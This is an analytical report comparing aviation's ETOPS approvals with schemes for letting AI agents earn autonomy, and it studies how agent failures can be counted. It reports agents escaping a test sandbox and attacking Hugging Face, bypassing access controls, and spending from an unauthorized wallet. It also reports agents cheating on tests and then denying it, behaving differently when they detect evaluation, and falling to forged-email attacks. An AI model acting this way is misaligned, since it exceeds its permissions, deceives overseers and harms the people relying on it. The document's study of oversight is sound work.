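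MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. City service could continue. The order will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, which will be hard to show from a driving record. If incidents like these happen on average once every six months, Waymo would have about a 60% chance of going three months on the freeway without one, even if it changed nothing. The evidence will have to come mainly from testing the cars in many different construction zones, on closed courses, in simulation or with a driver at the wheel, though the first round of fixes was presumably tested too.

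### One pilot in the cruise

Long flights already carry extra pilots so that crews can take turns sleeping, but two remain in the cockpit. EASA studied extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. It also did a preliminary study of flying with a single pilot for the entire trip.

Manufacturers wanted the change, and Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on a system that would let one pilot fly an A350 during long cruises. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the EU-funded research for EASA. Under the project's terms, EASA sought measures that would keep safety "at least equivalent" to that of present crews.

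The researchers drew up a framework for assessing the risks and examined the main hazards. They also tested pilots in simulators. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluated how flying alone affected pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when something failed.

A second pilot serves some of the same purpose as a second engine. Aviation doctors have traditionally accepted up to a 1% yearly chance that an airline pilot who flies with a colleague becomes incapacitated, or about one case in 900,000 hours. If every pilot were at that limit and spent six hours of each trip alone at the controls, a lone pilot would become incapacitated about once in 150,000 flights. With 1,000 such flights a day, that would be two or three times a year. Somebody would then have to notice, wake the resting pilot and get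 them into the seat. The time this takes is comparable to diversion time in ETOPS, except that the pilot taking over may still be half asleep.

Incapacitation is also easier to estimate than the loss of cross-checking. Two pilots check each other's work continuously, and nobody has a reliable count of the errors they catch. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists workload, fatigue and security as concerns too, along with small problems that grow into errors because no second pilot is there to spot them.

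EASA's 2025 report concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits. AIN reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. The finding doesn't establish how much more dangerous one pilot would be. Simulator sessions can show that pilots are overloaded, but no practical number of sessions could measure a change in an accident rate of a few per ten million hours.

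Pilots' unions took the report as confirmation of their view. IFALPA argues that automation should support two pilots and can't replace one without reducing safety. It also doubts that the new risks could ever fall to a tolerable level. In 1983 the federation was willing to accept longer twin-engine flights if the aircraft and routes met certain conditions.

*European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) reports that Airbus was expected to continue its research and that the pause followed strong union opposition. The unions may have had some influence, but EASA had already lowered expectations. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that January that the agency had moved its target from 2027 and had said cockpits would have to change first.

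One principle of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is to introduce AI incrementally, starting where a failure would do little harm and using that experience before allowing AI in more critical roles. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Learned AI can build up a record much as an engine model does, but the record of a learning system describes earlier versions that are no longer in use. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed guidance, which at first covers AI that assists people or works alongside them.

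### Differences from ETOPS

| | ETOPS | Driverless cars in California | One pilot in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Engine shutdown rate, with a numerical limit | Test miles, failure reports and a safety case | Safety equal to a two-pilot crew, with no agreed way to measure it |
| Steps | Minutes from an airport | Removal of the driver, then new roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours | None so far |
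| Ways to cut back | Shorter diversion time | Fewer cars, roads or hours; a person on board; suspension | Two pilots in the cockpit again |

ETOPS ranks flights by diversion time, and a flight at 120 minutes tests most of what a flight at 180 will need. California's steps for driverless cars don't follow a single scale like this. A freeway has no traffic lights and few pedestrians, but a car that misreads a lane closure there is moving much faster. Millions of miles in a city are therefore weaker evidence about how a car will perform on freeways than an engine's hours on short flights are about how it will perform on long ones. The DMV's 25,000 extra test miles for a new type of road make up for only a little of this weakness.

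California can, however, reverse a step more easily than aviation regulators can. A driverless car can usually pull over, while an aircraft in the middle of an ocean has to keep flying even if the regulator has just learned of a problem. Waymo's customers could also still ride on city streets after the freeway order.

Reduced crews lack an obvious first step because there is no stage between two pilots and one. Eastern's 75-minute flights in the Caribbean added only 15 minutes to an established limit, in a region full of airports. Airlines could imitate simulated ETOPS by having one pilot do all the work in cruise while the other stays seated and steps in only if necessary. This would record how often a lone pilot needs help, at little risk to passengers. It would not test how well a pilot takes over after being woken, which is the part of the plan that most needs evidence.

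## What records and tests show about AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with limited human direction. An equivalent of the engine shutdown rate for agents would need a failure that people can count and a unit of use. Both were fairly easy to choose for engines, because a stopped engine is hard to miss and engine use can be measured in hours. An agent's tasks can take seconds or hours, and some of its failures look like success to the person who assigned the work.

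### Tasks, actions or hours

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per task, such as running a command or sending an email, and fails seriously in one of every 1,000 tasks, or once per 50,000 actions. A new version does the same tasks with half the actions in half the time, and fails in just as many of them. Its failure rate per task hasn't changed, but its failure rates per action and per hour have doubled.

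Counting by task avoids this problem only while the tasks stay similar. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median turn at about 45 seconds, but by early January one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. A count of turns gives both the same weight, although the longer turn leaves 60 times as much time for something to go wrong. OpenAI likewise notes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that models that work on a problem for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent could become safer at every step and still fail in a larger share of its tasks if people gave it longer ones.

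Actions also differ in how much harm they can do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. If eight of those had caused serious harm, the rate would be 8 per million actions, or 1 per 1,000 irreversible actions. The second figure is a better measure of the danger, but it takes far longer to estimate. ETOPS regulators faced the same choice when they decided to count engine shutdowns on all flights instead of only on flights over the ocean.

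Popular agents get enough use for a reliability record, but counting their failures is much harder. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that average use of the tool is 20 hours a week. If that average holds for those people, together they pass 250,000 hours, the normal US requirement for an ETOPS engine, in less than half a day. These are hours that people spend with the tool, which may differ from the hours the agent runs.

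### What counts as a failure

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 618 as significant. Most of the rest described no real damage or a recoverable loss. Counting every report therefore gives a total about thirty times larger than counting only the severe ones.

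An incident count depends on where one event ends and the next begins. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated system they were running in and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Someone could record this as one incident, 1,200 misbehaving agents or 70,000 unauthorized messages.

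Researchers most often count cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check while defeating the task's purpose. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the record of each run, and labels both whole runs and individual actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat its tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheats the tool missed.

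*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its test tasks so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent used one. This method can't count shortcuts that nobody thought of. Asking the agent isn't reliable either. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in a set of AISI tests took banned shortcuts, and they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time when AISI asked about it afterward.

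An engine shutdown leaves a clear trace whether or not anyone wants to report it. A cheat that works leaves a passing score.

### How much freedom users give agents

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by the 750th session. The rise may overstate how much individuals change, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Airlines also earned longer diversion times through experience, but regulators set the conditions and checked the records, while each Claude Code user decides alone.

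Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Counting interruptions as failures would make an agent look worse when its user is attentive. While 32% of interruptions supply missing technical context or corrections, others happen because the agent is slow or because the user already has enough help to continue alone. California dropped disengagement reports for driverless cars for a similar reason.

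About 73% of the actions in Anthropic's larger sample appeared to have a human involved in some way. Much of the record therefore describes supervised agents, like self-driving test miles with a driver at the wheel. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic's study uses Claude to estimate how risky agents' actions are, but it doesn't measure how often those actions did harm. The data also don't show whether some actions were real. A financial trade may have been part of a simulation, and Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

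### OpenAI's 19 incidents and other counts

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a page for cases in which its models acted without authorization or against instructions. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers the September reports, the first under the company's new disclosure framework. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). They occurred between January and October 6, most of them in May or June.

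In one case that OpenAI classed as critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead. A second AI model, which graded the work, didn't consistently flag the behavior. In another case, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

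Late discovery of incidents would complicate any attempt to copy ETOPS for AI agents. Airlines have 96 hours to report an engine shutdown, but of the four June incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, it had not known about three until August or September. An incident rate calculated in July would have left out those three.

The list is also incomplete. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases is reasonable when the aim is to teach engineers about new kinds of failure, but it means the number of cases can't show how often failures happen. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that data from other affected sites showed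 the activity was more widespread than previously believed.

OpenAI does not give the total number of tasks behind its 19 incidents, so even a complete list would not show how often incidents occur. The rate would be about 1 in 50,000 if there were a million tasks, and about 1 in 5 million if there were 100 million.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has the same limitation because METR selected the cases. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own capability tests but not every attempt to cheat in those tests. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. That conclusion is less certain for incidents nobody noticed, because a catalogue can't include them.

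The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, examined more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 incidents of scheming, such as deception, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. That is about 1 per 260 transcripts, but people are more likely to post a transcript when something strange has happened. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, which could be due to more misbehavior, more users, or more interest in posting about it.

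| Record | Failures | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini on OpenAI's page | 19 incidents | Not given |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 reports, 121 of them severe | Unknown |
| oracore.dev on transcripts from X | 698 incidents | 180,000 transcripts that users chose to share |
| Anthropic on agents' actions | Not counted | 998,481 actions |

Incident reports can still show causes, as they did in aviation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should include and what information developers should keep for investigators. It discusses the tools an agent used and the agent's written reasoning, which can reveal why it acted. In one example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

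OpenAI staff with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before release had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. Boeing and the FAA dealt with the 737's early engine shutdowns in a similar way, except that OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume.

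### Tests that tempt agents to cheat

Testers can calculate a rate from a controlled test because they know how many runs there were. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

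| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. One cheat in five runs of one scenario, with none in the other 24 scenarios, would give an average of 0.8%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate on this test could be close to that of either neighboring model in the table.

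GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate also doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat. The FAA similarly had engine makers unbalance the rotors for the 3,000-cycle test. Such tests are good for exposing faults and comparing designs. Estimating a rate for real work would require knowing how often real tasks offer similar chances to cheat, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

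One score doesn't measure a model's overall reliability. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, but they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

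A test of 1,000 questions will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from how the risk varies between questions. They estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a model will respond to it with the unwanted behavior. This probability is tiny for most questions, and much of the total risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

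The method tracks how those worst probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of these probabilities follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the logarithm by about the same proportion. They use 1,000 questions to measure the trend from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%, then extend it to the worst 0.001%, which a model would meet in 100,000 questions.

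Here is an invented example. Suppose that questions at the 1% mark produce the behavior once in a million responses, and those at the 0.1% mark once in about 32,000. In powers of ten, the probabilities have gone from −6 to −4.5, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to about −2.5:

−4.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ −2.5

The worst of 100,000 questions would produce the behavior about once in 340 responses. Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly not have seen it.

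This extrapolation is more informative than a count of zero failures, but it depends on the trend continuing beyond the data. Butler and Finelli made a similar extrapolation for software in 1993 and could not prove that the trend would hold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are imperfect, can be sensitive to which questions are in the test, and can't remove chance from what happens after release. The test questions also have to resemble real use. Chat questions reveal little about an agent that works for hours, because an unwanted action may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

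### Models that recognize a test

An AI model can pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an unlikely story or an artificial file system, and behave differently because of them. An engine, by contrast, runs differently on a test stand only if the conditions there differ from those in flight.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real exchange, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse.

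*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that recognizing a test changed how models behaved. They took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. Training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in the study's tests, but some of that improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

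When a model can recognize tests, its measured rate of misbehavior can be far from its rate in real use. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured rate would be 1%, while the rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, would be 5%. Repeating the same test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. A test could also overstate the rate if a model misbehaved more because nothing in the test appeared to be real.

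OpenAI's staff saw failures in internal use that they had not seen in tests. The models may have recognized the tests and behaved differently in them, but the longer tasks in internal use could explain the difference just as well. Comparing behavior in tests with records of real use would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the same monitor checked both.

### Ten thousand tasks without a serious failure

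Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 realistic tasks, checks every result and finds no serious failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, the test can't rule out 300 serious failures a day, although the true number could be zero.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that the tasks are independent. If the monitor misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. Dependence between tasks can make the calculation much less accurate than that. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found strong evidence of such dependence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat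 accepted, 94% cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%) than agents that had seen an empty record (32%).

After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so rejection didn't reliably stop the spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, which is a cascading failure in the terms used for the engine calculations.

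If the 10,000 tasks came from 100 teams of 100 agents, and one serious failure would spread through its whole team, the test amounts to 100 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 teams. A million tasks a day would need 10,000 such teams.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, every failure caught | 3 in 10,000 tasks | 300 |
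| Independent tasks, half of failures caught | 6 in 10,000 tasks | 600 |
| Teams of 100, a failure spreads to the whole team | 3 in 100 teams | 30,000 |

Complete spread is an extreme case, and agents that work alone and exchange no messages come closer to the first row. But even these agents usually run the same model, so a situation that misleads one of them can mislead thousands on the same day.

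To lower the bound to one serious failure a day, the developer would need, in the simplest case, three million tasks without a serious failure. Customers would supply that many tasks in three days, far faster than an airline fleet builds up its record. But someone would have to check every result, and if the true failure rate equaled the original bound, about 900 of those tasks would fail seriously.

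## How an ETOPS-style approval for AI agents could work or fail

AI agents can build a long record within days, but someone still has to decide how much autonomy that record justifies. Several proposals since 2025 would let agents earn autonomy in stages, as twin-engine planes earned longer diversion times, but none appears to be modeled on ETOPS. The scheme below combines their ideas with the aviation rules, and nobody has tried it.

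### Proposals for earned autonomy

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers grade an agent's autonomy by the tasks it can do, by its role toward the user, or by the user's role toward it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the user only approves important actions and clears obstacles. At the fifth, the user can watch the agent and switch it off but can't otherwise intervene.

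They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, since a very capable agent can still ask permission before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction and bases its levels on how much accountability an organization will accept. It predicts that most real applications will stay at the lowest three of its five levels, where people can still interrupt the agent and reverse its actions.

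Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and a written argument that the agent stays within that level, and the body would run its own private tests. The certificate would cover one model with its prompts, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could void the certificate, though a minor update would qualify for a faster renewal.

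This resembles type design approval for an airplane-engine combination, but it relies on tests instead of a service record. The proposed test gives the agent no help at first, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. This measures the least help an agent needs to finish its tasks, but not whether it is safe to leave alone.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives rules for moving an AI agent between levels of autonomy. The agent has a separate level for each skill. It first observes, then drafts work that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally works alone under monitoring. For most promotions, the share of outputs needing correction must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. A person must also authorize the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections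 rise too far.

Under a literal reading of the rule, an agent that needed no corrections in either period would never qualify for promotion, because zero isn't lower than zero. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. They recommend planting checks in the work to test for this. Their trial, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge, measured the quality of the agent's answers, so it provides no evidence that agents promoted this way are safe.

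Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* adds that an agent's record at posting status updates should not count toward other tasks, and that trust should fade when an agent hasn't done a task for months. ETOPS also uses both ideas in some form.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept gradual promotion but object to letting good performance raise the final limit. In their scheme, the user sets that limit at the start, and only a new decision by the user can raise it. The agent's record can determine how much of the permitted range it may use. They are most concerned about records that the agent helped to produce, such as tests it ran on its own work.

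### A limit based on what people can still undo

Diversion time measures how long an aircraft must keep flying after something goes wrong. The closest equivalent for an agent is how much harm it could do before a person can stop or reverse it. For payments, this is easy to calculate:

exposure = money sent per hour × hours until someone can stop the agent

If an agent can send $1,000 an hour, a person checks its work every four hours, and freezing the account takes another hour, the exposure is $5,000, minus any payments the bank can still cancel.

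The payment system can also enforce the limit. It adds up the payments that nobody has checked and that the bank can no longer cancel, and it refuses new ones when the total reaches $5,000. Zhang and Zhang prove that such a limit holds whatever the agent does, as long as every relevant action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter and the monitor correctly identifies what each action will do. ETOPS can't offer a guarantee this strong, because no rule can stop a second engine from failing.

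Other kinds of harm need their own limits. An agent that manages files might have a limit on how many it can delete before the next backup. Diversion time is useful partly because it measures the danger from many different emergencies in minutes, but deleted files and misdirected payments have no sensible common unit. A good record with files shouldn't raise the limit for payments, or vice versa.

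As in ETOPS, there would be two approvals. The first would cover a model version together with its instructions, tools and memory. The second would cover the company using it, including its reviewers' competence and how quickly it can freeze an account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this division, pointing out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model.

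The approved configuration would be written down, like the CMP document for an aircraft. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old permission unsuitable. For an agent that handles invoices, they might look like this:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Control of the agent | The developer installs a new model |
| Capability | The agent gets access to a second bank account |
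| Delegation | The agent hands part of the work to another agent |
| Task or phase | The agent goes from drafting payments to sending them |
| Trusted information | The agent stores a line from a supplier's email as a permanent rule |
| Enforcement | The company weakens its logging |

The fourth can happen without any change to the software, and the fifth without anyone deciding to make one. Voiding the permission after every change would make the agent useless, so Zhang and Zhang propose listing in advance the changes that would leave it in force. Any other change would suspend it.

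Finally, companies would report each serious error within a fixed time, along with how many payments the agent had made and how many of those someone had checked. OpenAI's public list of incidents lacks those totals. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends keeping records of each important change and its effects, because an agent can become more capable without becoming more reliable.

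### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. A serious error means paying the wrong account or the wrong amount. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limit on unchecked, final payments | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | Suggest payments for staff to make | $0 | Developer's tests |
| First promotion | Pay invoices of up to $500 | $5,000 | 3,000 small invoices without a serious error |
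| Second promotion | Pay invoices of up to $5,000 | $50,000 | 30,000 larger invoices without a serious error |

At first the agent only proposes payments. Spacecraft operators have used the same approach. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes letting software choose actions without carrying them out, so that people can check its decisions safely. Simulated ETOPS gave airlines a similar way to practice.

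After 3,000 small invoices without a serious error, the rule of three puts the rate of serious errors below 1 in 1,000. Since no payment exceeds $500, the average loss should be below 50 cents per payment. The company accepts that and gives the agent its first promotion. If the agent makes 50 payments a day averaging $200, it reaches the $5,000 limit every 25 payments, so someone has to check its work twice a day.

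The agent continues to propose payments for larger invoices, which staff approve, and those proposals are the evidence for the second promotion. If payments are ten times as large, the error rate must be ten times lower to keep the average loss at 50 cents, so the requirement rises to 30,000 invoices. A company with 1,000 larger invoices a month would need two and a half years to reach that number. Thirty such companies using the same approved configuration would need one month, which is the reason for pooling the record, as regulators do with a world fleet. Checking the invoices at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or 50 hours per company.

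An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 invoices without an error. An agent with a tenth of that error rate would still fail the requirement about a quarter of the time. A more practical rule would allow one error if the record reached about 47,000 invoices.

Some months later, after 200,000 larger payments, a thief sends one company a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks. The agent pays $4,800 into the thief's account. One error in 200,000 is still only a twentieth of the permitted rate. But investigators find that the agents at all 30 companies accept new bank details whenever an email and an invoice agree, even if the same person could have sent both.

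The approving body returns every company to the first-stage limits and requires a person to confirm any change of bank details. The lower limits reduce total exposure across the 30 companies from $1.5 million to $150,000. As with the Trent 1000, the cause of the failure justifies the cut, even though the failure rate does not. The agent can still pay small invoices, so the body can respond to the flaw without shutting the service down.

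Users often reduce permissions on their own. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. But without a shared reporting system, the other 29 companies would not know about the mistake.

The developer's fix changes the approved configuration. To regain the higher limit, the revised agent has to process the old invoices again, resist a new set of forgeries, and spend a period proposing larger payments for staff to approve.

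### When versions change every few weeks

An approval that takes months is of little use if the developer replaces the model first. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a version is replaced after two months and takes one month to build the record for its second promotion, it can use that promotion for only one month.

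The company could keep using the approved version for payments while the new one works in proposal mode. That is safe if the old version has no serious known fault, though the company goes without any improvements in the meantime. A developer can also run the new version on all 30,000 stored invoices within hours, whereas engine makers can't repeat an old fleet's flights with a new engine. The replay would reveal many errors that the old version didn't make, but it couldn't show how suppliers would answer the new version's questions or what new frauds thieves would try. The result would be even weaker evidence if the developer had trained the model on those invoices.

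Regulators could give partial credit for the old record, as EASA does for derivative engines. How much credit is reasonable depends heavily on how confident they are that the new version is no worse, as in the driverless-car example from Zhao and colleagues. An outside body would find it hard to judge whether a new AI model is worse, because the answer depends on how the developer trained it, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive.

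Agents that learn during use are harder to approve, because their behavior can change between one payment and the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should always rest on current evidence, and that this is more difficult when the agent learns or modifies itself. The simplest answer for the invoice agent is to let it remember facts, such as a supplier's address, but not new rules for approving payments. This works for a narrow task, but the same restriction would remove much of the value of an agent hired to improve its own methods.

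### Copies with the same flaw

Companies that use the same model share its flaws. Engines of one type share design flaws too, but they usually fail one at a time, while one forged email can mislead every copy of an agent at once. The scheme therefore needs a limit on total exposure as well as one for each company. If the approving body decides that one flaw should never cost more than $1 million, 30 companies can't each have a $50,000 limit, because their total exposure would be $1.5 million. Either the limit has to fall to about $33,000, or only 20 companies can get the promotion.

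Companies may also use a second AI to check the first. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 payments and the checker misses 1 error in 100. If their mistakes are independent, an error gets through once in 100,000 payments. If a tenth of the agent's errors have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, errors get through about 11 times as often. Using a different developer's model as the checker should help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program is a reason not to assume that the two models' errors are independent.

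Updating a few companies first would limit the damage from a new flaw. EASA applied similar reasoning when it ordered heavily used Trent engines to be separated, which kept one weakness from affecting both engines of an aircraft.

### When a good record doesn't predict what happens next

An AI model that recognizes a test might behave well in order to get approval, which an engine can't do. An agent that misused its access only when a payment exceeded $100,000 would have a perfect record at $5,000, and more payments of that size wouldn't reveal the problem. Even an honest and careful agent could do worse with larger invoices, because they may involve contracts, currencies or disputes that small ones don't.

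Proposal mode deals fairly well with the ordinary version of the problem, because the agent works on larger invoices before it is allowed to pay them. It does much less about deliberate misbehavior, because an agent that behaves well when a person has to approve its work may behave differently once nobody does.

For that, the approving body needs evidence about how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, is trying to gather such evidence at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training rewards models for undermining control over them, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. This work resembles the FAA's review of an engine's design more than a count of engine shutdowns. It can reveal reasons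 for concern, but nobody yet knows how to turn a clean result into a failure rate. Monitoring isn't a complete answer either. METR reports that one of its staff found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems within three weeks.

These doubts support Zhang and Zhang on the fixed ceiling. The company should set the ceiling at a loss it could bear even if the agent's record turned out to be worthless. The record can then justify less frequent checks or larger payments below that ceiling, without having to guarantee how the agent will behave.

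### People who attack on purpose

Unlike the volcanic ash that can stop an aircraft's engines, thieves look for weak targets, so an AI agent's failure rate measured without attacks can be useless once attacks begin. An agent's record on 30,000 genuine invoices doesn't show how well it detects forged ones. If the record also included ten forgeries and the agent caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A thief with a working forgery also has a reason to wait until the agent's limit rises from $500 to $5,000.

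The response is to test with deliberate attacks before each promotion and treat any successful attack as a flaw in the configuration, however rare. But testers can try only the attacks they think of. The enforced limit is more dependable because it caps the loss even from an attack nobody foresaw. It still allows both good and bad payments under the cap, so a thief could take the whole $50,000 before the next check. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge the same gap in their proof, which shows that an agent stays within its ceiling but not that it does what its user wanted.

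### Harm that nobody can reverse

A company can write off a $50,000 loss, but it can't recall customers' medical records after an agent has published them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions only for routine, low-stakes tasks that can probably be reversed. Agents in health care or critical infrastructure would get permissions that vary with the risk.

The arithmetic supports this caution. Suppose an agent's mistake could do $1 billion of damage, and people still accept an average loss of 50 cents per action. The mistake would have to happen less than once in 2 billion actions, and showing that directly would take 6 billion actions without one. Aviation regulators avoid such a test by multiplying the failure rates of two engines, but this wouldn't work for two copies of one model, because they are too alike to fail independently.

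For such actions, the scheme should probably have no final promotion. A person would approve each one, however good the record, or the developer would find a way to make it reversible, such as delaying publication by a day. This would limit what agents could do, and approval would only help if people kept reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues warn of users who approve actions without thinking, which would make the safeguard ineffective.

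### Who would grant or refuse permission

The FAA has legal authority to demand engine records and to refuse approval. AI companies have recently let outsiders examine some of their internal work, but under agreements that the companies wrote or negotiated.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

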